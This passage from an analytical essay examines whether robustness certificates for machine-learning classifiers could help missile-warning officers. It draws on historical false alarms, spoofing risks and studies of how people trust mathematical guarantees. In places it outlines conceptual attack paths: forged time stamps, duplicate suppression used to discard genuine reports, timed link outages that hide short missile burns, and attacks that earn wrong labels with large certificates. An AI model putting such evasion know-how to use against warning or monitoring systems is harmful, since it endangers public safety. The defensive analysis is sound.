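According to Hayes, STRATCOM's 2011 instruction says that the computers handling warning messages track each message, control for its age and remove duplicates. Duplicates are normal because the system sends the same report over a fast path and over a slower one that should survive an attack. The excerpts Hayes quotes describe these functions as a way to manage parallel communications and do not explain how the system authenticates messages. Without authentication, an intruder could change an old message's time stamp. If the software recognized duplicates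 only by an identifier, an intruder might also send a false report first and cause the system to discard the genuine one as a copy.

Even when messages are authenticated, an intruder who blocks the link can hide a launch, although the missing messages should reveal that something is wrong. The instruction required theater warning units to report an outage immediately if they expected it to last more than two minutes. Some short-range missiles burn for less time than that, so a brief, well-timed interruption could hide the whole burn without requiring an immediate report.

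It also matters where the system adds the tag. If the satellite signs the raw frames, the tag protects them all the way to the ground, but if the ground station signs only the finished track, an intruder can replace the frames beforehand and get a valid signature on a false track. An authorized person can also misuse a valid key. In 2000, an attacker took control of the sewage system in Maroochy Shire, Australia, and released about a million liters of sewage. Satchidanandan and Kumar describe the attacker as a disgruntled former employee with the credentials to issue commands, and argue that network security cannot stop such insiders.

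A satellite can sign its data only after its detector has converted infrared light into an electrical signal. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2019), in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, write that this kind of conversion "fundamentally cannot be authenticated". They survey attacks that exploit this by using an outside signal to alter a measurement through flaws in the sensor or its wiring. Cryptography can prove that a particular satellite produced a frame at a particular time, but if a decoy rocket was in view, the frame will still carry a valid signature.

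## What has deceived real warning systems

Missile warning systems have raised false alarms since at least 1960, when a new American radar in Greenland reported the Moon as a missile attack. Declassified files and official inquiries describe several such errors in enough detail to compare them with what a certificate covers. The comparison is hypothetical because, as far as is publicly known, these systems followed fixed rules and had no learned classifier to certify. For the natural sources in the table, the undisturbed data are what the sensor would have recorded without the Moon, the fire or the glare.

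| Incident | What arrived | Perturbation set that could describe it | Would a norm certificate have applied? | What exposed the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thule radar, 1960 | Strong echoes from the rising Moon | Moon echoes at any position and strength | No, the echo was far stronger than a missile's | The computer predicted no impacts |
| US warning satellite, 1975 | An infrared flash about 1,000 times as bright as a missile launch | A bright source at any position, with any intensity and duration | No, the flash was far too bright | Later reports pointed to a pipeline fire |
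| NORAD, 1979 | A simulated attack on the live display | Anything the simulation could produce | No, the false data replaced the real picture | Satellites and radars had detected nothing |
| NORAD, 1980 | Random 2s in place of zeros in missile counts | Changes to a few digits | No, the fault came after the analysis | Counts were erratic and differed between command posts |
| Soviet satellites, 1983 | Sunlight reflected from clouds | Reflections at all plausible Sun angles and cloud heights | Probably not, but the readings are not public | Five missiles were too few for an attack, and radars saw none |
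| Russian radar, 1995 | Accurate echoes from a Norwegian research rocket | None, since nothing disturbed the data | Yes, but it would only have protected a correct label | The rocket was not heading for Russia |

None of the six is known to have been deliberate deception, although some American experts suspected a Soviet laser in 1975. The Moon and sunlight are natural sources, and the flash was probably an industrial accident. The 1979 and 1980 alarms came from errors inside NORAD, and the 1995 rocket was a scientific experiment.

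### The Moon, a fire and sunlight

On October 5, 1960, days after the Thule radar site began operating, the rising Moon set off NORAD's highest alarm level, according to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a declassified Air Force history. The radars swept two fans of radio energy across the sky, one 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other 7 degrees, and the Moon crossed the upper fan 20 minutes after the lower one. The computer predicted no impacts, so the staff treated the alarm as false. The delay also suggested a false alarm, because a missile 3,000 km away that climbs at 3 km per second would cross the gap between the fans, about 180 km at that distance, in around a minute.

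An echo from the Moon takes about 2.6 seconds to return, while an echo from the edge of the radar's range takes about 0.03 seconds. By the time the Moon's echo arrives, the radar has sent many more pulses, so its computer can match the echo to a recent pulse and calculate a distance that is much too short.

The echo is also very strong. The Moon's radar cross-section is roughly 660 billion square meters. Echoes weaken with the fourth power of distance, and the Moon is about 128 times as far away as a missile at 3,000 km, but its echo is still about 2,500 times (34 dB) as powerful as that of a missile at that range with a cross-section of 1 square meter. This ratio is far above the −6 dB limit for certifying both labels. A Pentagon review, *DDRE BMD Assessment* (1961), called Moon echoes "numerous and powerful", though detecting even one had been remarkable a few years earlier.

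Accounts differ on how seriously people took the alarm. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes a "frantic flap" across the continent, with bombers waiting on runways. Wright (2015) writes in *The Moon and Nuclear War* that the radar reported a massive attack with 99.9 percent certainty. Ray mentions neither. He drew on the contractor's final report, but as an official historian he also had some reason to make the response look calm. If the 99.9 percent figure is right, this is an early example of a warning system assigning very high confidence to a false event.

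Engineers soon stopped Moon echoes from reaching the computer, but other sources of false alarms appeared. Electrical interference from test equipment and from vehicles near the antennas produced alarms in a single fan. Orbiting satellites and their fragments then set off both fans. Engineers fitted suppression kits to the vehicles, confined the test equipment to shielded rooms and, in July 1961, changed the system to reject satellites. Each remedy covered one physical source, and engineers designed it only after that source had caused trouble. A certificate for physically defined disturbances would have the same limitation, because it would cover only the disturbances somebody had thought to include.

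Radars that watched for bombers across the Arctic had even more trouble. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues (1975), in *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, describe a four-month test in 1958. One type of radar raised some 9,750 automatic alarms, and evaluators judged only 14 percent of them genuine. They suspected that clouds, ice and electronic interference, among other causes, had set off the rest. Another type raised up to four false alarms a minute, and its operators lost confidence in it.

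On October 18, 1975, an infrared satellite 22,300 miles above the Indian Ocean detected a flash 1,000 times as bright as the launch of a Soviet long-range missile, and then its infrared sensors blacked out, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US laser mirrors to Moscow*. Most observers came to blame an unusually large fire at a Soviet gas pipeline, though some experts thought the Soviet Union had blinded the satellite with a laser. If a flash that bright fell on the same pixels as a launch would, and didn't saturate them, it would change the image by 2,000 times the largest radius that could protect both labels equally.

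Sunlight probably caused the Soviet false alarm of September 26, 1983. The usual explanation is that high clouds reflected it into a satellite's sensor. The warning system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He later explained that a real attack would have involved far more than five missiles and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. The evidence is weaker than for the American cases because it comes largely from the recollections of Petrov and other Soviet officers rather than from declassified logs.

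Postol (2022), in *A Route to Armageddon*, explains how satellite designers can reduce interference from sunlight reflected by cloud tops. If a designer halves the length and width of the area a detector watches, the detector receives a quarter as much reflected sunlight but the same amount of light from a missile's plume, which is small enough to still fit inside the area. American satellites therefore used thousands of detectors, each watching a small area. Russian satellites have mostly avoided the bright background by watching for missiles at the edge of the Earth.

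Of the six cases, a certificate might have helped most in 1983, though probably not a norm certificate. Engineers could define a perturbation set by the Sun's angle and cloud height, because they can calculate the angle at any moment and simulate reflections from clouds at many heights. The guarantee would still fail wherever a reflection produced the same data as a plume. Outsiders cannot tell whether that happened without the 1983 readings, but the system's rules did classify the reflections as launches.

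### Errors after the sensors

On November 9, 1979, a simulated Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live display. Press reports said somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this account a distortion, because the data came from software that was testing NORAD's computers and somehow reached the live display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

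In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) gave Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, Defense Secretary Harold Brown's account of the alarm. The display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, and NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the data were false. But within a minute, officers at other command posts had noticed inconsistencies. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. Officials ruled out an attack in less than six minutes, but the alarm still led NORAD to launch ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without him.

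A certificate for a classifier at the sensors could have stayed valid throughout, because the false data entered the system after that point. A certificate for a classifier at the display would have had the same weakness as with a replay, because the simulation was meant to look like an attack.

Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated the next alarm for the Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. NORAD constantly sent messages to other command posts to test the communication lines. These messages had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles detected. On June 3, 1980, a faulty chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. The display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, showed two missiles and then, 18 seconds later, more. The command's duty controller ordered bomber crews to start their engines.

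Within minutes, all the command posts had concluded that the data were wrong. No sensor had detected a missile, the numbers followed no logical sequence, and different command posts were receiving different numbers. *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), a NORAD chronology, lists counts such as 200 and 2,000 that appeared suddenly. The error returned on June 6, when NORAD ran the computers in the same configuration to find the cause. But in July, Brown told Carter that NORAD could not get the suspected chip to fail again.

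This is the only one of the six disturbances that an L0 ball describes well, because changing 000 to 200 alters a single digit. But a program that gave the same label to every count within one digit of 000 would also ignore a genuine report of 200 missiles. NORAD chose a better remedy, a cyclic redundancy check. The sender calculates a short code from the message, and the receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ. This catches a chip that alters a message after the sender calculates the code, but an intruder could calculate a new code for a false message.

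NORAD also changed the line-check messages so that they no longer looked like attack warnings. To prevent a repeat of the 1979 alarm, it moved software testing to a separate $16 million site, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before that alarm but had not received the money. In 1985, GAO testified that false events were still occurring.

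### Real objects and wrong conclusions

In other cases, the sensors measured a real object accurately, but people or software misjudged what it was. On January 25, 1995, a Russian warning radar detected a four-stage research rocket launched by Norway. By Postol's figures, the rocket was moving at 4.7 km per second when its last engine stopped, and it reached a peak altitude of 1,383 km. He compares its flight with that of a missile meant to explode high above the Earth and blind Russia's radars before a larger attack.

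Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice did not reach the radar crew. Further tracking showed that the rocket would not land in Russia. Postol also notes that Russia had a full set of satellites in the orbits it used to watch for American launches. He calls the episode "the dog that didn't bark", presumably because those satellites reported no attack. The Russians needed to know the rocket's purpose, which even a valid certificate for the label "rocket" would not have established.

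NORAD made a similar mistake about a real missile on March 15, 1980, when Soviet forces launched four submarine missiles in a training exercise. One missile's early path seemed to be toward the United States, so senior officers held a conference to assess the threat.

In an earlier case, the label itself was wrong. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979) describes a call at 4 a.m. on October 3, 1979. A West Coast radar had reported, with "high confidence", a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. No second radar confirmed it. Hart and Goldwater identify the object as a rocket body about to fall from orbit. A few weeks earlier, another radar had also reported a falling space object with "high confidence". A classifier that made this mistake could also have issued a valid certificate for the wrong label.

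### Deliberate interference

Many of the clues that exposed these errors existed only because nobody had designed the false data to deceive. The Moon rose too slowly to be a missile, and the faulty chip sent different numbers to different command posts. An adversary able to insert false messages would try to send every command post the same plausible sequence.

Hart and Goldwater also worried that a real attack could follow false data. They found "an air of confusion" in June 1980 even after the crews had decided the data were wrong, and they asked whether those crews could have recognized a genuine attack then. An adversary might create such confusion on purpose, without needing to fool anyone for long.

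Wainstein and colleagues acknowledge that an enemy could deceive or black out the radars at Thule and its sister sites, but point out that doing so might itself warn of an attack. That risk gives an enemy planning a surprise attack good reason to leave the radars alone, but it would not deter someone who wanted to cause a false alarm or wear down the crews.

In September 1961, the Air Force tested its radars in Greenland by flying aircraft past them, some releasing chaff, strips of metal that create false echoes. The radars detected and tracked every aircraft, according to Wainstein and colleagues. The missile-warning radars evidently did less well against jamming. After tests that summer, the Air Force requested ten improvements costing more than $40 million. The first three, including a noise monitor and a jamming simulator, were in place by May 1962. Ray does not describe an enemy jamming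 attack on these radars.

The public evidence on lasers is mostly about research and tests. Odom wrote in *Items of Interest from the NMCC Visit* (1978) that Carter seemed unaware of some vulnerabilities of the warning satellites, which Odom linked to Soviet laser research. In 1977, the CIA installed a telescope on a mountaintop in Iran to detect Soviet lasers pointed at satellites in low orbit. According to The Space Review, the agency abandoned the site during the Iranian revolution, before the telescope became operational. The evidence it was meant to collect may therefore never have existed.

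American lasers certainly reached satellites. Los Angeles Times' *Despite Thaw, U.S. Continues 'Hosing' of Soviet Satellites* reports that ground stations in Hawaii and New Mexico illuminated Soviet spacecraft. Air Force officials said they were only measuring distance, but other intelligence sources believed the aim was to disrupt infrared equipment. In 1997, the Army twice fired a powerful laser at an infrared camera on an American satellite 260 miles up to test how vulnerable such sensors were. Physics World's *Empire strikes back* (1997) reports that the beam illuminated the camera without destroying it. At the altitude of the 1975 satellite, a beam with the same spread would be about 7,400 times weaker. Damage would be much less likely there, though the light from a missile's plume weakens by the same factor.

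In recent wars, confirmed interference with satellite services has mainly affected navigation and communications. Russia and Ukraine have both jammed satellite navigation, and a cyberattack disabled thousands of satellite internet modems as Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Neither kind of attack is evidence of how jamming would affect a missile-warning radar.

American intelligence agencies credit China and Russia with ground-based lasers that can disrupt satellite sensors, but there appears to be no confirmed public case of either country dazzling a warning satellite. The United States is also developing counterspace weapons. In September 2026, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink announced weapons in orbit for "space control" (U.S. Space Force, *SecAF announces on-orbit space control weapons*, 2026). The announcement provides no data on what a warning sensor would record during an attack.

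Warning radars have also come under physical attack. In May 2024, Ukrainian drones struck a Russian missile-warning radar near Armavir, and commercial satellite images showed damage. A robustness certificate cannot replace the data from a radar that has stopped working, and losing the radar may leave a crew with only infrared data.

### What the record leaves out

These incidents show what kinds of disturbance occur, but they are a poor guide to how often each kind happens. Between January 1979 and June 1980, Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine conferences held to deal with sensor detections or changes to the sensors. Another 147 conferences evaluated possible threats to North America. Only four alarms in that period led to the next level, a threat assessment conference, which brought in more senior officers. GAO lists five because it includes the June 6 alarm.

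Official records of false warnings have large gaps. NORAD's spokesmen estimated that faulty equipment sent false information two or three times a year, but nobody kept records of these failures before June 1980. The public did not know about a smaller version of the June alarm, on May 28, 1980, until the National Security Archive published documents about it in 2012. The archive released more files in *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). One declassified memo, *Daily Report Item* (Odom, 1978), describes a seven-minute conference that ended when NORAD found a computer error at one radar. Soviet and Russian records are much less open.

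If none of the 147 possible threats involved deception, the true share would probably be below about 2 percent, by the rule of thumb applied earlier to False Track Reduction. This assumes that investigators would have recognized a deception, and it applies only to peacetime. An adversary might save its methods for a war, when the share could suddenly become much higher. The old incidents also cannot show how an adversary would attack a learned classifier, since the warning systems involved did not use one.

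Supporters of norm certificates can fairly reply that a small perturbation would not appear in such a record. Investigators studied alarms that alerted bombers or woke senior officials, but if a tiny change made software discard a real missile track, there would be no alarm to investigate.

The way older satellites handled data strengthens this reply. According to Postol, the detectors on one American satellite produced up to 34 million readings a second, but the satellite discarded more than 99.9 percent of them, mostly the weaker ones, and sent only about 22,000 a second to the ground. It also recorded brightness in only 32 levels. If the levels were evenly spaced, each step was about 3 percent of the full range, almost the same as the usual L-infinity limit of 8/255. A perturbation within that limit could therefore move a reading by no more than one step, and investigators would have had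 little chance of finding it later.

The reply is less persuasive for false alarms, because an adversary who wants to cause one does not need to be subtle. For hidden launches, analysts have a partial check in peacetime. Odom noted in 1978 that the satellites recorded launches almost every day, so analysts could compare the software's results with launches they knew about from other sources. This would reveal accidental misses, but probably not a method that an adversary was saving for a war.

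If the Space Force stored the raw data from its current SBIRS satellites with the classifier's labels, analysts could search for rejected tracks whose labels change after a tiny alteration to the data. The search would find tracks worth investigating but could not prove tampering, because some ordinary tracks also lie close to the boundary between labels.

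## What a certificate would tell a warning officer

An analyst who searches stored tracks for signs of tampering can take months. A warning officer has minutes, and would probably see a certificate as a short line beside the software's label. Suppose the line gives the label "launch" and a certified radius of 1.16, as in the earlier examples. Written out in full, it means:

> If the received data differ by less than 1.16 from what an undisturbed sensor would have recorded, the classifier would have given the undisturbed data the same label.

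The certificate's statement is exact, but the officer still does not know whether the condition it depends on holds, whether the label is correct, or whether somebody spoofed the track.

Put another way, the guarantee means that either the undisturbed data would also have been labeled "launch", or something changed the data by at least 1.16. This version may be more useful to an officer because it rules out the possibility that an intruder turned a quiet scene into a "launch" with a smaller change. It also suggests checking next whether anything could have made a larger one.

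### Four tracks with the same display

Suppose four tracks reach the officer on different days, each with the label "launch" and a radius of 1.16. The first is an ordinary missile launch. The second is also a real launch, but an intruder has altered the frames by 0.8 to try to hide it. The third is a decoy rocket. The fourth is the replay of last year's launch, which differed by about 22 from the undisturbed data for the day of the replay.

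| Track | Size of the perturbation | Does the condition hold? | What the certificate establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary launch | 0 | Yes | The undisturbed data would be labeled "launch", but they are the data that arrived |
| Launch with a small digital alteration | 0.8 | Yes | The alteration did not change the label |
| Decoy rocket | 0 | Yes | The undisturbed data would be labeled "launch", because the decoy was really there |
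| Replay of an old launch | About 22 | No | Nothing about today's scene |

All four certificates are valid, but only the second protects the officer. The decoy is the most awkward case because the certificate's condition holds and its conclusion is true, but the officer may still believe that an attack has begun.

### How far a certificate moves the odds

A certificate could still serve as a statistical clue if real launches received certificates much more often than false tracks did. The Space Force's figures give a rough idea of how much more often. With 6,500 potential events a month and 1,200 false ones for each real one, about 5.4 events a month are real. If software removes 80 percent of the false tracks and none of the real ones, it still labels about 1,300 false tracks as real, or 240 for each real one.

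No published figures exist for how many of them would earn certificates. Suppose that 90 percent of the real tracks and 60 percent of the remaining false ones do:

| Tracks in a month | Real | False | False tracks for each real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.4 | 6,495 | 1,200 |
| After the filter | 5.4 | 1,299 | 240 |
| Certified | 4.9 | 779 | 160 |
| Not certified | 0.5 | 520 | 960 |

A certificate would improve the odds that a track is real from 1 in 240 to 1 in 160. This is a factor of 1.5, because the software would certify 90 percent of real tracks and 60 percent of false ones. For a certified track to be at least as likely real as false, the software could certify no more than about five of the 1,299 false tracks, or 0.4 percent.

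The two Space Force figures probably count different things, so the true starting odds may be quite different. If 500 of the 6,500 events were real, the filter would leave 2.4 false tracks for each real one, and a certificate would reduce that to 1.6. The factor would still be 1.5, but the officer would start from much better odds. Hayes notes that in recent wars armies may fire hundreds of missiles in a day, so the starting odds can also change overnight, which a certificate does not account for.

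In this example, a missing certificate is a stronger clue than a certificate, because it lowers the odds that a track is a real launch by a factor of four. Ignoring every uncertified track would still be dangerous. A crew that did so would avoid 520 false tracks a month but miss one real launch in ten, or six or seven a year, and STRATCOM would call each miss a "mission failure".

An adversary could also change the rates. The 60 percent figure describes accidental false tracks, whereas the Shadow Attack is designed to produce wrong labels with large certificates. If every false track an adversary created received a certificate, while real launches still received one 90 percent of the time, a certificate would make a track slightly less likely to be real.

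Sampling error in randomized smoothing adds a few invalid certificates. At an α of 0.001, the average could be as high as 6.5 a month if all 6,500 tracks are certified, which is more than the number of real events. It could be as high as 1.3 a month if only the tracks left after the filter are certified.

The chance that any one track's certificate is invalid is at most one in 1,000, which is a minor concern. "Invalid" means only that the stated radius is too large. The label may still be correct, and the error matters only if the size of a disturbance falls between the true radius and the stated one. The officer has far more doubt about whether the track is a missile at all.

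But a warning officer who saw "99.9 percent confidence" beside the word "launch" could seriously misread the figure, which is how often the sampling gives a valid radius. In the example, fewer than 1 percent of the certified tracks are real launches.

### The charge of security theater

In their position paper, Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may currently provide more "security theater" than security, meaning that they make people feel safer than they are. Words such as "certified" and "guarantee" suggest complete protection. An organization that believed them might see no need for other defenses or might stop improving its classifier, which could leave the system easier to attack than before, even if the mathematics were correct.

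In missile warning, the worst version of this mistake would be to trust a certified infrared track without waiting for radar. The crew would then replace a safeguard that works against deception of any size with one that works only against small changes.

Cullen and colleagues consider the argument that a partial guarantee is better than none. They accept that it improves security but expect false confidence to outweigh the benefit. They also consider the objection that certificates are meant for technical users, who understand the limits. They answer that less technical people will eventually depend on these systems and may overestimate what a certificate covers. A general who receives a warning report is a plausible example.

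The case for a partial guarantee seems stronger than they allow if the certificate doesn't replace any other checks. An intruder who has to change the data by more than 1.16 has fewer possible attacks than one who can succeed with 0.1, and other checks are more likely to detect the larger change. The benefit is modest, though, because a change of 1.16 spread over a million pixels is still far too faint for anyone to see.

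They also write that a certificate's absence is currently the only reliable, actionable information it can provide. If a certificate is missing, a small change might alter the label, or at least the program could not rule this out. That is worth knowing whether the cause is an attacker, interference or a faint launch. It gives the officer good reason to look at the track again and compare it with other sensors, but software should not discard a track for lacking a certificate.

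The size of the radius is less dependable. An analyst could rank tracks by radius and examine the smallest first, but Cullen and colleagues describe this as a heuristic without theoretical support, and the Shadow Attack could defeat it.

They call for empirical research on how complacent people would become. They suggest learning from differential privacy, a field that also offers mathematical guarantees to people who mostly cannot check the mathematics.

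### How people read a mathematical guarantee

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about one person from the results of an analysis, usually by adding random noise. Like a robustness certificate, it covers only certain threats, and its strength is set by a number, here called the privacy budget. Some of the first smoothing certificates also used differential privacy in their proofs.

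A warning officer cannot assume that a certificate for the classifier protects the data at every other point in the chain. Differential privacy has a similar limit, because its protection depends on where the noise is added. In the "central" version, an organization stores people's true records and adds noise only to what it publishes, so a hacker who breaks in can still read the records. In the "local" version, each person's device adds noise before sending the data, so the hacker finds only noisy records.

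In *I need a better description*, Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021) collected 76 descriptions of differential privacy from companies, government agencies, news outlets and academic papers, and wrote six typical versions. One version called differential privacy the "gold standard" of privacy. They surveyed 2,424 people about sharing their salaries or medical records. The descriptions made people expect more protection, but the threats they expected protection from depended on the wording, and those expectations could be wrong for the system in question. None of the six descriptions made people more willing to share.

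People did respond when the researchers addressed a particular threat. Among those who worried about hackers, the odds of agreeing to share were about three times as high when they were told there was no such risk as when they were told the risk was high. Naming the guarantee evidently did less than addressing their specific concern. A warning officer's main concern is probably whether the missile is real, and a certificate cannot establish that.

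An earlier study, *Towards Effective Differential Privacy Communication for Users' Data Sharing Decision and Comprehension* (2020), did find that people became more willing to share their data. Cummings and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier study's method. Its researchers tested whether people had understood the description, showed it again to those who had not, and excluded anyone who failed twice. Warning crews train and take tests, so in this respect they may resemble those participants more than they resemble a member of the public who reads one sentence on a website.

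In *Models Matter* (2024), Smart, Nanayakkara and colleagues tried to write better explanations. In their first interviews, four people saw a diagram of the central version that showed a "privacy barrier" between the stored data and the published reports, with the hacker on the same side as the data. Two of the four still said the barrier would keep hackers out.

The researchers then tested other explanations on 698 people. The most successful was a table, modeled on food nutrition labels, that listed who could and could not see a person's data. It raised scores by about one correct answer out of five compared with the best earlier text. Explanations that only described the process, or compared it to a disguise, did not significantly improve scores. The table listed the same threats the questions covered, so some improvement was unsurprising. Smart and colleagues reply that this is acceptable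 if those are the threats people need to know about, and the same argument would apply to a warning display.

People's sense of how well they understood the guarantee was almost unrelated to how many questions they answered correctly. The only explanation that significantly increased their sense of understanding did not significantly improve their answers. *Don't Look at the Data!* (2023) notes a similar gap in earlier research. An organization therefore cannot find out whether its crews understand a certificate by asking them if they do.

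A more direct test of mathematical proof comes from finance. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people to imagine they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser invest some of it. One group had a human adviser. The other groups had an AI adviser with either no quality information, a certificate from a German inspection agency, or a formal proof that it worked correctly.

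| AI adviser | Trust (1 to 5) | Average investment | How well people felt they understood it (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No quality information | 3.16 | €51,673 | 2.95 |
| Certified by an agency | 3.06 | €54,454 | 3.16 |
| Formally proven | 3.04 | €56,020 | 3.30 |

The differences in trust and investment were not statistically significant. The median investment was €15,000 higher with the proven adviser than with either of the others, but individual amounts varied so much that the difference may be due to chance. The proof did significantly increase people's feeling that they knew how the adviser worked, although they had received only a brief description of it.

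This is some evidence that the word "proven" does not automatically produce blind trust. It applies only weakly to missile warning, because the money was imaginary and the participants were not experts. The description also guaranteed correct results, which is much more than a robustness certificate can guarantee.

The outcome of the investment had a far larger effect than the proof. On average, people who learned that their adviser had made money rated its dependability at 4.9 out of 7, and those who learned of a loss rated it at 3.4, although the researchers had told both groups that market conditions were partly responsible. Warning crews might judge certificates by outcomes too. If 160 certified tracks were false for every real one, a crew could reasonably conclude that certificates are useless and then ignore a missing certificate when it mattered.

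### Advice in a military task

The best evidence on how future officers treat automated advice comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). The researchers tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people of similar age from an earlier survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each person had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. An AI or a human analyst then usually offered an opinion, and the person could change their answer.

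On the easier tasks, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. These rates include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of trials and the public in 45.1 percent. These figures probably overstate how often people distrusted the AI. The researchers counted a person as following advice only if they switched answers, so many of the "rejections" may have been agreement. The 516 trials reported for the cadets are close to the 524 or so that the design would produce if it included every easier task with AI advice, even those in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer.

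The experiment also varied how it described the adviser, which is the closest it came to testing the effect of a certificate. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of trials when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6 percent when they read that testing was still under way. Among the public, the rates were nearly equal, at 11.7 and 11.4 percent.

Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' reaction as well-calibrated trust. Outside the laboratory it often would be, because well-tested systems tend to be more accurate. But the researchers chose at random whether each piece of advice was right, regardless of the description, so "extensive testing" was no evidence that the advice on the screen was right. The word "certified" could mislead a careful officer in the same way, because it sounds like a reason to accept the label. People with military training may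 pay more attention to such assurances than others do.

The experiment did not test errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the software raised no alert. A crew would make this kind of error if it missed a launch that the software had labeled a false track. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review that found people make more errors of over-reliance when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. If a filter discarded no real launch for years, its first mistake could therefore be especially hard to catch.

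No published experiment appears to have tested how robustness certificates affect operators, in missile warning or any other field. A useful one would give trained crews simulated shifts with and without certificates, include certified decoys and replays, and count false reports and missed launches. To collect enough data without waiting months, the experimenters would need to show far more launches than a real shift contains, and the higher launch rate could itself change how carefully crews look.

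### Wording for the display

Until somebody runs such an experiment, the wording has to rest on evidence from other fields. The results from differential privacy support stating which disturbances the guarantee does and does not cover, and avoiding symbols of general safety. Smart and colleagues note that Google moved away from the lock icon in its Chrome browser because some people thought it meant that a website was safe, when it meant only that the connection was secure. For the same reason, "stability check" would be a better name than "certificate".

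The display should also explain its numbers. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) notes that naming the privacy guarantee without its privacy budget tells people nothing meaningful, and reports that explanations based on odds worked better than sample outputs. "Certified" is equally uninformative without a radius and a norm. Few officers would find "L2 radius 1.16" helpful on its own, so the display should translate it into physical terms. *We Need a Standard* (2025) warns that people less comfortable with numbers often struggle even with improved numerical explanations, which is another reason to test the wording on the crews who would use it.

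Two recent proposals deal with what to show when there is no guarantee. *RankCert* (2026), which uses simulated students to choose an AI tutor, requires every abstention to appear as a fixed sentence, so that nobody can turn it into an implied recommendation. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) describes a certificate that shows when a case falls outside the conditions for its guarantee and includes an action to take, such as deferring to a person. The second idea would suit a warning center, although its statistical guarantee also depends on new cases resembling the old ones.

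These explanations take time to read. Anita McCorvey, who led the team behind False Track Reduction, told Sodders that she wanted to minimize what operators have to read and evaluate, so that only the final decision is left to them. One solution is to show the label, the result of the check and the radar status at once, and let the officer open the rest. Crews would need to learn the exclusions in training rather than during an alarm.

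The caveats could also be lost when a crew reports a launch by voice. According to Hayes, the first voice report of a theater missile launch gives the unit's call sign, whether there is one launch or several, the country of origin and, if required, the areas at risk. It has no place for the conditions under which a proof holds. Crews should therefore leave the check out of voice reports, since "certified launch" would sound like confirmation to anyone who could not see the screen.

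For the infrared track with a radius of 1.16, using the invented certification rates, the full display might read:

> The software labeled this track a launch, and the label passed a stability check on the last 100 frames from infrared satellite A. Radar has not detected anything yet. If errors or tampering changed these frames by less than 1.16 units in total, the software would have given the original frames the same label. One unit is one pixel going from black to full brightness in one frame. The check does not cover decoys or other real heat sources, replayed data, changes made after the software labeled the track, or larger changes to the frames, including most laser dazzling. On average, sampling error makes the limit too high in no more than 1 of 1,000 checks. This is not the chance that the track is a missile. A pass does not show that the label is correct. In peacetime, tracks with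 this label and result have included about 160 false tracks for every real launch.

If the program could not certify the label, the display would keep the sensor and radar lines and replace the rest with:

> Stability check: NOT PASSED. A very small change to the data might change this label. The track may still be a real missile. Compare it with data from other sensors.
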